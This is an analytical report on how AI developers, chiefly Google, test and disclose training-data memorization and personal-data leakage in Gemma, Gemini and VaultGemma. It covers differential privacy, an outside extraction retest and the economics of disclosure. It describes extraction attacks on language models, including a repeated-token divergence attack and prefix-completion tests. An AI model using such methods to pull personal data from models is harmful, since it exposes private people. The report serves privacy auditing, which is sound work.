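Google published the first results for Gemma in March 2024. *Gemma* (2024) reports that the company filtered certain personal information out of the training data, then checked whether the text the models had memorized still contained personal data. It used Google Cloud Sensitive Data Protection, a service that scans for many categories of personal data, such as names and email addresses, and rates each find as low, medium or high severity. The scan found no high-severity data in the memorized text, and Google plotted the rates for low and medium severity.

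The same report shows how much the choice of text can affect a memorization rate. Google first used a method from earlier reports and found a much lower rate for Gemma than for PaLM, one of its older models. But the two models' training data had little in common, which distorted the comparison. A different estimate gave them about the same rate.

In August 2024, *Gemma 2* (2024) again reported no high-severity data. It reported lower-severity personal information in 0.00026 percent of memorized data. That figure is hard to take literally, because even a single find would give a higher rate unless there were at least 385,000 memorized outputs. Even if the model had memorized 1 percent of the passages in the test, Google would have had to test more than 38 million of them. Its samples for Gemini 2.5 and VaultGemma were between 700,000 and about a million.

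The percentage may really be a share of all the passages tested, which would mean two or three finds in a million. If the model had memorized 1,000 of those million passages, those finds would be 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the memorized text, about a thousand times the published figure.

The model card for Gemma 2 (Google, 2024) lists tests for memorization, including the risk of exposing personally identifiable information. Google reports that the results were "within acceptable thresholds" for its internal policies, but gives neither the thresholds nor the results.

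Google reported much lower memorization rates for Gemma 3 than for earlier models. The version with 1 billion weights memorized the least, and the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion differed little. Near matches, which Google calls approximate memorization, were about 24 times as common as exact ones, so a test that counted only exact matches would have missed about 96 percent of the memorized text. Google scanned the memorized text for personal data and found none.

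Google ran the same kind of test, using more than 700,000 training documents, on Gemini 2.5, its main commercial model family in 2025. The scan again found no personal data in the memorized text. Google describes approximate memorization as less severe than exact memorization. That makes sense for a news article, but a near match can still contain all of Oldenkamp's phone number.

Google also tried a divergence attack on the Gemini 2.5 models, filling the prompt with one token repeated many times. This can make a chatbot stop behaving like an assistant and produce unrelated text, some of it from its training data. Google sent 3,750 such prompts, 30 for each of 125 characters. The models diverged about 59 percent of the time, and about 0.2 percent of the diverged outputs matched training data. Those four or five outputs per model, often boilerplate code or web content, are far too few to estimate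 how often the attack would reveal personal data.

### What the automatic scan can overlook

Google designed the scan to miss as little personal data as possible, even though this produces many false alarms. It therefore believes that the results probably overestimate the personal data in memorized text. That reasoning is fair when the scan finds something, but a result of zero can't be an overestimate, and the concern then is that the scan missed some personal data.

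The scan misses any leaked detail in a passage that didn't count as memorized. It also ignores context, which is one reason for its false alarms and can make it miss personal data. For example, a sentence saying that the mayor of a small town is on sick leave may contain no name, number or address, but it is personal data under the broad definition because anyone who lives there knows who it is about. Rules that look for standard identifiers are likely to miss it.

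The largest uncertainty is how much text Google scanned. The company writes that the rate of personal data was "below our detection thresholds", and the threshold depends on the number of memorized outputs. If a model had memorized 0.01 percent of 700,000 passages, Google would have had only 70 to scan. Even if the scan found nothing, up to about 4 percent of the memorized text could still contain personal data, by the rule of three. With 7,000 memorized passages, the limit would be 0.04 percent. Google shows its memorization rates in charts with a logarithmic scale, so readers can only estimate the count. These limits also assume a simple random sample, whereas Google spread its sample across different sources.

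The scan's broad rules cover names, among other things, and many 50-token passages of ordinary web text contain a name. Since the scan raised no alarms, not even false ones, it probably had little text to check, or the text was mostly material such as code and software licenses. Google could settle the question by publishing the number of memorized outputs it scanned.

### Newer documents with less about privacy

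Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no memorization section, although the reports on the three previous generations had one. The company writes that it filtered the training data to remove certain personal information and to reduce the risk of "recitation" (the model repeating its sources). It gives no figure for how well the filtering worked.

The policies that Google tests Gemma 4 against also don't include one on revealing personal information. They cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. Google reports "minimal" violations, but that result doesn't seem to cover personal data.

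Google doesn't explain these omissions, and it may have run the tests without publishing them. The omissions matter more for an open model than for a chatbot that Google runs itself, because people can download Gemma 4 and keep it. Google encourages developers who build on the model to use privacy-preserving techniques, but those developers have no published figure for how much personal data it has memorized.

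Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives results for five automated tests of content safety, tone and unjustified refusals. None is a memorization test or a separate privacy test. Each result is a change from Gemini 3 Pro, such as 0.10 percent for text safety, so readers can't work out how often either model broke a policy. The card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card for its policies and test methods.

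That arrangement fits a plan Fortune reported in 2025, when a Google spokesperson said the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, warned that this could leave fine-tuned versions without their own results, even though they can behave very differently from the original. Experiments by Goel and colleagues support his concern, since fine-tuning on office tasks made models much worse at judging what to share.

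According to the same article, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model "frontier", meaning one of the most advanced. Small and old models memorize phone numbers too, so this is a poor way to decide which models to test for leaks, though it may be a sensible way to decide which to test for help with biological weapons.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) names malicious use and loss of control as its two main areas of risk. It also covers dual-use capabilities, such as knowledge that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Its introduction doesn't mention privacy. A test of whether Grok refuses to reveal someone's address could fall under malicious use, but a memorization test would not fit easily under any of these headings.

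### The published tests side by side

The broadest comparison of developers comes from Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, who scored 186 reports that developers released with their models. They gave each report a score for seven topics, one of which was privacy and data protection:

- 0: no evaluation reported
- 1: a vague mention without details
- 2: concrete results, but little about the method
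- 3: enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation and put it in context

The table's rows for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Ai2 are based on these scores. The scores show how much each developer had published by the third quarter of 2025, not which kind of test it ran. They don't cover the system cards for models released in 2026. Ai2 is a nonprofit that publishes its models' training data as well as their weights.

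| Developer, model and date | Kind of privacy test | Sample and result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Memorization, with a scan for personal data | A "large portion" of the training data; no personal data in the memorized text | Number of passages tested and memorized; margin of error for the zero; the training data needed to repeat the test |
| Google, Gemma 3 (March 2025) | Refusal | A large number of hostile requests; low violation rate overall | The requests; the rate; a separate result for personal data |
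| Google, Gemini 2.5 (July 2025) | Memorization, with a scan for personal data | More than 700,000 documents; no personal data in the memorized text | Number of memorized outputs; margin of error for the zero; the training data |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 (July 2025) | Memorization, by divergence attack | 3,750 prompts; about 0.2% of diverged outputs matched training data | A count of outputs with personal data; the training data |
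| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | General content safety only | Small changes from Gemini 3 Pro | Any memorization or separate privacy result; the prompts; absolute rates |
| Google, Gemma 4 (July 2026) | General content safety only | "Minimal" violations of policies that don't list personal data | Any memorization or separate privacy result |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | None named in the card's introduction | None given there | Privacy as a named area of risk |
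| OpenAI (releases up to the third quarter of 2025) | Not recorded by the survey | Average score 0.47 | Most of the detail needed to judge a test |
| Anthropic (same period) | Not recorded by the survey | Average score 0.11 | Nearly all detail |
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | None reported | Score 0 | Any privacy evaluation |
| Mistral (releases up to the third quarter of 2025) | None reported | Average score 0 | Any privacy evaluation |
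| DeepSeek (same period) | Not recorded by the survey | Average score 0.8 | Most of the detail needed to judge a test |
| Ai2 (same period) | Not recorded by the survey | Average score 0.17 | Nearly all detail, but outsiders can run their own tests on the training data |

An average near zero can hide one good report among many empty ones, but that is unlikely for Anthropic. Its averages on all seven topics fit a total of nine releases, which would mean that a single release earned one point for a vague mention of privacy. Meta's record is more uneven. Llama 3 scored 2 in April 2024, and the other six Meta releases that the survey lists individually, including Llama 4, scored 0. (These seven scores average 0.29, although the survey's table of developers gives Meta 0.5.)

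The low score matters less for Ai2 than for the others. Cooper and colleagues could run an extraction test with a control group on its OLMo 2 model because the training data was public. Outsiders cannot run the same test on Mistral's or Anthropic's commercial models.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Google had the highest privacy average of the 16 developers in the survey's main table, at 1.13. The average for industry as a whole was 0.29. Judging by the quarterly averages, all 186 reports together earned about 50 points for privacy, and the 13 Google releases listed individually earned about a third of them (17).

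This makes trends in the scores hard to interpret. The 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025 all scored 0 for privacy, and the 11 released in the third quarter averaged 0.64. That increase amounts to only 7 points across the 11 models. Two Google entries that the survey dates to July 2025, Gemini 2.5 (3 points) and Gemma 1.1 (1 point), probably account for 4 of them.

The size of the rise also depends on how Gemini 2.5 is dated. Google had already published a short card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring, around the time Meta released Llama 4. If Reuel and colleagues had counted Gemini 2.5 in the second quarter with the same score, the averages would have been 0.13 and 0.40, and the rise would have been less than half as large.

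In the survey's best-known comparison, developers' own reports averaged 0.72 across all seven topics, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.62. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers selected the two groups. They collected developers' release reports whether or not they contained evaluations, and gave a 0 for every topic a report left out. They found third-party papers by searching for phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" a given topic, so a paper that evaluated nothing was unlikely to appear. They kept only the peer-reviewed papers from 2024 onward.

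A fairer comparison would also leave out the developers' zeros. Of the 13 Google releases, 8 scored above 0 for privacy, and those 8 averaged 2.1. That is still below the third-party figure of 2.62, but much closer to it than Google's overall average of 1.13. The comparison is still inexact because the third-party figure covers every topic and Google is the strongest developer on privacy.

Reuel and colleagues also used a statistical model to account for differences such as the year and the type of organization, and developers still scored lower on privacy. But such an adjustment cannot correct for papers the search missed.

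The figure of 0.72 may be too high for release reports. The survey's quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models in each quarter, come to 0.55 for the 186 reports. The higher figure presumably includes evaluations that developers published after release, which the researchers also collected.

A developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing gets a score of 0, the same as one that doesn't test. Gemini 2.0 scored 0 for privacy on its release in December 2024, but Google published memorization results for Gemini 2.0 models the following year, when it reported on Gemini 2.5. Google may have run those tests before or after the release.

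A score of 3 does not mean that the test was good, either. Reuel and colleagues state that they assessed whether developers reported evaluations, not whether the methods were sound. *Gemma 2* scored 3 for privacy, although its published rate of personal data is hard to reconcile with any likely sample size. The lowest scores are the most reliable. The researchers searched each developer's website by keyword as well as reading its reports, so an ordinary reader would probably have found nothing where they recorded a 0.

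## What did an outside team find in a model reported to memorize nothing?

Even a fully reported test may not show whether a different test would give the same result. In September 2025, Google reported no detectable memorization in VaultGemma, an open model with a billion weights. Researchers at the University of Illinois then ran a different test, using passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, and the model completed 7.6 percent of them word for word.

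### What the guarantee limits

Google trained VaultGemma from scratch with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google split long documents into several sequences and combined short documents into one.

The training method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training in two ways. It computes a separate gradient for each sequence and shortens any gradient above a fixed length, which limits how far one sequence can move the weights. It then adds up the gradients of about 518,000 sequences, mixes in random noise to obscure whether any one sequence was included, and adjusts the weights. Google repeated this step 100,000 times.

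Differential privacy made the model less capable. *VaultGemma* reports that the model scored 11 percent on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, compared with 40 percent for a Gemma 3 model of similar size that Google trained without differential privacy.

The full definition, as Cebere and colleagues state it, adds a small allowance, δ, to the simple limit of e^ε:

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the record) + δ

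For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2 and δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Including one sequence in the training data can therefore multiply the probability of a result by at most about 7.4 and add at most δ.

Suppose Marta Oldenkamp's phone number occurs in only one training sequence, and that without that sequence, the chance of training a model that gives her number in response to a certain prompt is 1 in 10 billion. With the sequence, the chance is at most about 1 in 1.2 billion.

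### Why repeated text weakens the guarantee

Under the guarantee, every copy of a text is a separate record. Some copies come from Google's sampling procedure, which could select a document up to seven times, though fewer than three for most sources. Others come from websites that copy one another. DP-SGD limits the effect of each copy, but five copies move the weights in much the same direction, and the program adds no extra noise to compensate.

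To find the limit for five copies, apply the inequality five times, removing one copy each time. Every step multiplies the probability by up to e², so ε rises from 2 to 10. The δ terms also accumulate. For Oldenkamp's number, the limits are:

| Training sequences with her number | Limit on ε | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | About 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 5 | 10 | About 1 in 390,000 |
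| 7 | 14 | About 1 in 7,100 |
| 12 | 24 | No limit |

*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (2024) used a more exact calculation and found that ε still grew almost in proportion to the number of records in an example of DP-SGD with δ held fixed. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that its own measure of privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of records.

The guarantee of ε = 2 applies to each sequence, not to each person. Dozens of websites copied the choir newsletter, so the guarantee alone doesn't rule out that the model learned Oldenkamp's number. Google acknowledged in its announcement of *VaultGemma* that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. It added that protecting each user would be a better choice when a developer can tell which data belongs to whom.

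A model with a weakened guarantee may still not leak. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four small models, including VaultGemma, on email addresses and phone numbers repeated up to 50 times. When they fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, it reproduced none of the items with ten or fewer copies, 6.3 percent of those with 20 and 45.8 percent of those with 50. VaultGemma's original guarantee does not cover data added later.

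When the team fine-tuned the four models with differential privacy at ε = 5, none reproduced any item, even at 50 copies. By the simple rule, the limit on ε for 50 copies is 250, which is no protection in practice. VaultGemma's result is weak evidence, because its accuracy on a three-way reasoning task fell to 32 percent, about the same as guessing. Gemma 2 2B's result is better evidence, because the model still scored 74 percent on that task.

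### How the retest chose its passages

Google found no memorization when it ran discoverable extraction on about a million passages from across the model's training data. The test could detect memorization, since it had found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. But most passages in a broad sample probably have few copies in the training data, and models seldom memorize text that is rarely repeated.

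In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) deliberately chose passages that a model was likely to have memorized. They took 15,000 passages from a public contest in extracting training data and kept the 14,460 that were still valid after conversion to VaultGemma's tokens.

Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, describe how the contest's organizers had selected them:

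1. They searched the Pile for 150-token sequences that occurred at least five times.
2. They gave the first 100 tokens to GPT-Neo, a model trained on the Pile.
3. They kept a sequence only if GPT-Neo produced the last 50 tokens exactly.
4. They removed the first 50 tokens, leaving contestants a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.

The contest's instructions, in a copy hosted by Ecosyste.ms, describe the passages as "somewhat easy-to-extract". Two of the organizers they list, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Chiyuan Zhang, later worked on VaultGemma, so Google's team would have known about this harder test.

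Accounts of the contest differ on how often its passages occur in the Pile. *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (2023) and *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) state that each passage occurs only once. If so, repetition would be a less obvious explanation for VaultGemma's matches. That claim may be a misreading of another contest rule, which requires each prefix to have only one continuation in the Pile. The step-by-step account by Al-Kaswan and colleagues is more convincing.

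### What VaultGemma completed

| Model | Exact matches, one try | Near or exact matches, one try | Exact matches, five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | Not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | Not reported |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 passages exactly, roughly 30 percent fewer than Gemma 2 2B would have. Diwan and colleagues conclude that differential privacy reduces memorization but does not eliminate it.

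The size of the reduction is uncertain. Gemma 2 2B is about twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is closer in size but was trained on different data. VaultGemma is also worse at predicting text in general, which could lower its score even on passages it had not memorized. A fair comparison would need a model with the same size and training data as VaultGemma, trained without differential privacy.

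The retest's other main weakness is that it has no control group of passages that VaultGemma never trained on. VaultGemma's training data isn't public, so the researchers know how often each passage occurs in the Pile but not how often, if ever, the model trained on it. Some matches could be due to predictable text rather than memorization.

Earlier experiments give a rough estimate of how often a model completes passages by guessing. GPT-2, which did not train on the Pile, completed 1.8 percent of 1,000 contest passages in the test by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, and 1.9 percent in *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* (Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues, 2023). GPT-Neo completed about 45 percent in both. Google describes VaultGemma as similar in general ability to this version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights, so a guessing rate of around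 2 percent is plausible. If that is right, most of VaultGemma's matches came from memorization. The true guessing rate could be lower, because GPT-2 may have trained on some of the same web text, or higher, because a newer model may be better at guessing standard computer code.

At least one match is very hard to explain as a guess. When given the first half of a hash, a random-looking string of characters computed from a file, VaultGemma produced the second half exactly. This is good evidence of memorization, but a hash is not personal data. Diwan and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,100 passages contained personal data, so 7.6 percent is not a rate of personal data leaks.

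### The 200 prompts about people

In a second test, the researchers sent VaultGemma 200 short prompts that asked for the contact details of someone with a common first name. They searched the web for the details it gave and confirmed that 2 of the 200 responses contained real people's information.

In one of the two cases, the prompt asked for Mark's phone number. The model added a surname, an employer, an email address and a phone number. The researchers found a real employee with that name and confirmed the email address exists. For the phone number, they report only that the country code is correct. Because the prompt didn't specify which Mark, details of any real Mark would have counted. The model could also have guessed the email address from the employer's usual format. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not calibrated evidence of memorization.

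The 200 prompts included only 60 different ones, because the researchers combined six templates with ten first names. The model always chose its most probable token, so a repeated prompt would produce the same response, and the two hits could be one response counted twice. If they came from two different prompts out of 60, the rate would be 3.3 percent, compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 to 11.5 percent. If all 200 prompts had been independent, that range would be roughly 0.1 to 3.6 percent. The test shows that VaultGemma can output real people's details, but it doesn't establish how often, or whether the model memorized them.

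### Can both results be true?

In *Two numbers from VaultGemma* (2026), a commentary on the dispute, Dreben argues that both results can be right because the tests measure different things, and that neither disproves the guarantee. That is the most likely explanation. Google mostly tested ordinary passages, while the retest used passages that an earlier model had memorized. A model can meet a limit of ε = 2 per sequence and still reproduce text that appeared in hundreds of sequences.

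The samples must differ greatly, though. A million passages of web text and code must include some that many sites copy, such as software licenses. If VaultGemma completed those at the retest's rate of 7.6 percent, 38 of them would be enough for a 95 percent chance of at least one match. Google found none, so its sample probably contained fewer than about 40 passages as easy to extract as the contest's. The contest's passages may be much easier to extract than most repeated text. *Ethicist* (2023) warns that extraction rates on them may be higher than on randomly selected passages. The 7.6 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate of VaultGemma's rate for repeated text in general.

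Dreben mainly objects that nobody specified in advance which tests would count. He proposes that developers publish their privacy tests before they know the results, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. If Google had committed to a test on heavily repeated text, it could not easily dismiss the Illinois result as coming from the wrong kind of test.

### What Google could release

Google does not appear to have replied publicly to the retest. On the model's Hugging Face card, Google says the original result "strongly validates" the training method's ability to prevent the model from retaining individual training examples. That claim is reasonable for text in a single sequence. Google's product page for VaultGemma goes further. It describes differential privacy as a way "to prevent memorization and leaking of training data examples" and does not mention repetition. *Private Tuning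 of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 conference talk by Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, presented VaultGemma's training as proof that differential privacy works at production scale. Its abstract does not mention the retest.

Google could resolve most of the disagreement without publishing its training data. The most useful release would be a count of how many times each of the 14,460 passages appears in VaultGemma's training data, including near-copies. Passages that never appear would serve as the missing control group, and the rest would show how quickly extraction rises with repetition. Google could also publish the same counts for the passages in its own test, and the results of both tests on a matching model trained without differential privacy.

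Outsiders also can't fully check how Google calculated ε. Dreben's companion note, *VaultGemma receipt completion under the pre-registration proposal*, lists six missing details. Four concern the calculation: the length at which Google clipped gradients, how it averaged them, how often it sampled each sequence and which version of its accounting software it used. The other two would identify the exact model and test setup, so that later testers could be sure their results were comparable.

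With the copy counts, researchers could test the guarantee where it is strongest, on passages that occur in only one training sequence. VaultGemma should complete these at most about 7.4 times as often as similar passages it never trained on. A clearly higher ratio would suggest an error in the guarantee or in Google's implementation of it. If the model completed only heavily repeated passages unusually often, the retest's results would be consistent with the guarantee.

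## What gives a developer reason to test or report too little?

Google and the Illinois researchers got very different results from VaultGemma, mainly because they chose different passages. A developer that tests its own model chooses the passages alone, along with the data types, languages, prompts, number of attempts and rule for counting a leak. It also decides when to stop and what to publish. Even if it has a fair reason for every choice, the resulting figure can be misleadingly low.

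### How reasonable choices add up

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer wants to know how readily its model gives out contact details. It starts with a demanding test of 10,000 people whose email addresses or phone numbers occur many times in the training data. For each person, it puts training text before the question, writes in the language of that text, makes 100 attempts and accepts the right answer in any format. The model leaks the details of 1,000 people. The developer then makes the changes below one after another, each time testing 10,000 people.

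| Change to the test | A fair reason for it | People whose details leak |
|---|---|---|
| Test phone numbers only | A model can guess many email addresses from names | 400 |
| Choose people at random from the training data | The rate then describes the average person | 100 |
| Replace the training text with ordinary questions | Users don't have the training data | 40 |
| Ask every question in English | Most of the product's users write in English | 30 |
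| Make one attempt per person | Few users ask the same thing 100 times | 10 |
| Leave out numbers that appear on the owner's website | Anyone can already find them | 4 |
| Train the model to refuse the four prompts that still work, then repeat the test | The result should describe the model that the company releases | 0 |

None of the first six changes lowers the count by more than a factor of four, but together they lower it 250-fold, from 10 percent to 0.04 percent. Results from real tests can also vary widely. In the GPT-J experiments by Nakka and colleagues, changing only the prompts and the number of queries changed the leak rate for phone numbers about 40-fold. There is less evidence for the language step. Szep and colleagues found that leak rates differ between languages, which supports this step only indirectly.

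The demanding test covers the people most at risk, so its rate of 10 percent would be far too high as an estimate across everyone in the training data.

The last change is the hardest to defend. The developer could truthfully report no leaks in 10,000 tests, but it would have fixed only the leaks it already knew about. A new random sample of prompts might well produce about four more. The rule of three doesn't apply, because the developer has trained the model on the test's failures.

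A developer can also bias the result by when it stops checking the test for mistakes. It will probably check after finding 400 leaks, and may find some mistakes, but it has less reason to check after finding only four, so it is more likely to miss mistakes that hide leaks.

### What companies have said about privacy tests

The most direct evidence on developers' motives is CNIL's *Questionnaire sur l’application du RGPD aux modèles d’IA* (2025), which summarizes 27 responses to a French consultation's questions about testing AI models for extractable personal data. Private companies submitted 17 of the responses.

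Several respondents considered existing techniques too weak for a robust analysis and said there was no agreed method. CNIL also asked whether a measured level of leak risk could determine when a model itself falls under data protection law. Five respondents said nobody could set such a threshold, and four said it was possible. Many respondents complained about the time and staff that testing requires, especially for companies already working to comply with the EU's AI Act. Some worried that developers could tune their models to pass, particularly if the tests were public and lacked variety.

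Because there is no agreed method for measuring leaks, a cautious developer may hold back a figure it doesn't trust, and a less scrupulous one can pick a favorable test without breaking any standard.

The responses also suggest why a documented leak could be expensive. Several respondents accepted that the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, should apply to a model once someone can extract personal data from it. People could then make demands about the model as well as the training data. No respondent wanted the law to require retraining in every case, but one suggestion was that developers should never be able to call retraining disproportionate in certain cases, including some where memorization is proven, as it could be by a developer's own test.

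One respondent proposed exempting companies that use another firm's model and could not have known that personal data was extractable from it. Such a rule would give those companies a reason not to ask whether the model leaks personal data.

Sixteen of the 27 people who answered the questionnaire worked in legal roles, and none had a technical role in information security. So their answers are better evidence of companies' legal worries than of how good the tests are. They don't establish that any company has avoided a test for legal reasons.

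Reuel and colleagues likewise attribute the scarcity of privacy results to a lack of reliable methods. They contrast this with environmental costs, which developers used to report but largely stopped reporting. A lack of reliable methods doesn't fully explain the scarcity of memorization results, because Google had a method it considered good enough to publish for three generations of Gemma.

### Motives inferred from other kinds of tests

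Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at nonprofits, and three at universities or a civil society group. The interviews covered all seven of the survey's topics, from bias to environmental costs, so applying the answers to privacy tests takes some inference. The researchers found the interviewees through their own professional contacts and don't treat them as representative.

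One interviewee, who works on model design at a for-profit US company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." A memorization test does little for adoption or business metrics, because it mostly protects people like Marta Oldenkamp, who may never buy the product. If other companies decide the same way, many will run such tests only when the law requires it.

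Another interviewee, who develops evaluations at a for-profit company in Canada, said that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." The remark was about environmental impact, but it could easily apply to leaked phone numbers, which are more embarrassing than high electricity use. However, nobody quoted in the study describes a company hiding bad results from a leak test.

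One interviewee also said that designing new evaluation frameworks was "incredibly time consuming", and another cited a shortage of research staff. Limited time and staff are a good explanation for the absence of tests that need canaries or many reference models. They are a less convincing explanation for the absence of discoverable extraction tests, which need few resources and which a developer can set up once and reuse.

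The evidence on release deadlines is indirect. About 13 percent of the developers' own evaluations in the survey appeared after the model's release, and these tended to be more thorough than those published at launch. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 came out a year and a half late. Developers may have run out of time before launch, or they may have preferred to publish when fewer people were paying attention. Either way, early customers had to choose a model without the results.

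Competition could discourage reporting too. If one developer publishes a leak rate of 0.5 percent and its rivals publish nothing, readers may conclude that only that developer's model leaks. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill on transparency for the most powerful models, it warned that without the law developers could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". This is a prediction about safety work in general, and Anthropic made it in support of a bill, but a developer's admission of the pressure is still notable.

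A developer might also keep quiet to avoid spurring on its rivals. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning helps others defend themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory is ahead, and the competitor may speed up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads therefore keep quiet more often. The theory fits leak tests poorly, because a language model that recites phone numbers isn't necessarily advanced. A competitor would learn more from details of the training data, which a thorough memorization report might reveal.

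### When does silence look bad?

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that firms with good results will publish them and so force other firms to do the same. Smith gives a short version of this well-known argument in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*.

Suppose firms' test results are spread evenly between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), and each firm can publish its true result at no cost or stay silent. Buyers assume that each silent firm has the average result of all the silent firms. If nobody publishes, that average is 0.5, so every firm with a better result gains by publishing. The remaining silent firms then average 0.25, so those above 0.25 publish as well. This continues until even the firms with bad results have published, because buyers would assume something worse if they didn't. Economists call this unraveling.

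The argument depends on everyone knowing that the firm has a result. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains that managers hold back information, even when publishing it would not help a competitor, because outsiders can't tell whether they have any. A firm with a bad result can stay silent and appear never to have tested.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of firms that have not tested, and let T be the result at which a tested firm gains nothing either way. Tested firms below T stay silent. At T, publishing must be worth the same as the average that buyers assume for silent firms:

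T = [p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × T × T/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × T]

The first term on top represents the untested firms, whose expected result is 0.5. The second represents the silent tested firms, whose results lie between 0 and T and so average T/2. The solution is

T = √p ÷ (1 + √p)

If buyers know that half of all firms test, but not which half, then p is 0.5 and T is 0.41, so the worst 41 percent of tested firms stay silent. If 90 percent of firms test, the worst 24 percent of those that test stay silent.

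| Share of firms that test | Tested firms that stay silent | Untested firms, out of 1,000 | Firms hiding a result, out of 1,000 | Silent firms that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 500 | 207 | 29% |
| 90% | 24% | 100 | 216 | 68% |
| 99% | 9% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

More testing doesn't immediately reduce the number of hidden results. That number is slightly higher when 90 percent of firms test than when half do, because more firms have a result to hide. But a firm's silence becomes much more suspicious. Most silent firms have nothing to publish when half of firms test, but about two-thirds of them are hiding a result when 90 percent do.

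Dye finds in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms hide fewer results when investors are more likely to know whether a particular firm has a result to disclose. Developers would therefore find it harder to hide a bad result from a leak test if they had to state only whether they had run the test.

The harm from publishing can keep firms silent even if everyone knows that they have tested. Suppose publishing causes a firm a loss of 0.1 on the same scale, whatever its result. The firm will publish only if its result beats the average of the silent firms by more than 0.1. If T is the result below which firms stay silent, that average is T/2, so T − 0.1 = T/2 and T is 0.2. The worst 20 percent of firms stay silent. With leak tests, the legal risk probably grows with the number of leaks, which would give the worst firms an even stronger reason to stay silent.

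### How well the theory fits leak tests

Sellers in real markets often don't disclose everything. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of hidden quality in AI markets, cites research on food labels showing that producers of healthier food disclosed voluntarily and others often didn't. It adds that sellers can delay bad news or make it hard to understand, and that AI developers can be selective about what they put in a model card.

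The unraveling theory has two further problems when applied to leak tests. It works only if buyers penalize silence, and the people whose data leaks are often not the buyers. A company choosing a chatbot may care a great deal about its own files but very little about an old choir newsletter. The theory also assumes that a published result is truthful and that the firm can't change it. A developer that designs its own test can get a result of 0.04 percent instead of 10 percent without publishing anything false, so a firm with a leaky model can publish a flattering number instead of staying silent.

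The simple model also treats testing as a matter of luck, but developers decide whether to test, and a duty to publish the results can discourage them from doing so. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show that firms investigate their products' risks more when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory, because they can keep quiet about bad results. This holds when firms aren't liable for harm and when they are liable only for negligence. Under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even if it was careful, the two disclosure rules have the same effect.

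A law requiring developers to publish any leak-test results they have could therefore reduce testing unless it also required them to test. Polinsky and Shavell's result is theoretical and concerns products in general, so it can't show how large the reduction would be.

### Reasons to test anyway

Developers also have their own reasons to look for leaks. An interviewee from a for-profit company told Reuel and colleagues that firms run evaluations partly from a "desire to reduce risk surface", to decide how much risk to accept. A security team has to find a leak before fixing it, whether or not the company publishes the result.

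Researchers at the developers have put real work into these tests. Meta's researchers released the PrivacyGuard toolkit in the same year that the company released Llama 4. Meta reported no privacy evaluation for Llama 4, though it may not have used the toolkit on that model.

Business customers can make testing commercially worthwhile. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on patient records has good reason to ask how much of them the model will repeat, and a developer that can answer may win the contract. According to the interviewee, helping product adoption is one of the few things that reliably gets an evaluation run. Such customers seem to have some influence, since the companies that King and colleagues studied generally trained on consumers' chats but not on business customers' data. However, customers may ask about other risks first. A university researcher told Reuel and colleagues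 that companies worried about their reputation tend to focus on toxic output, because their risk managers understand it.

The chance that outsiders will find a leak has a less predictable effect. It can encourage a developer to test first, to avoid learning about a leak from the press. But Schaefer (2022), in a model of company managers whose private information may leak out, finds that a higher chance of exposure has two opposing effects. It makes bad news harder to hide, but it also makes investors think better of a firm that stays silent and has no bad news leak out, so a manager has more to gain by trying to hide it. By the same logic, a weak outside test that finds nothing could make it more profitable for a developer to stay silent about a leak it knows of.

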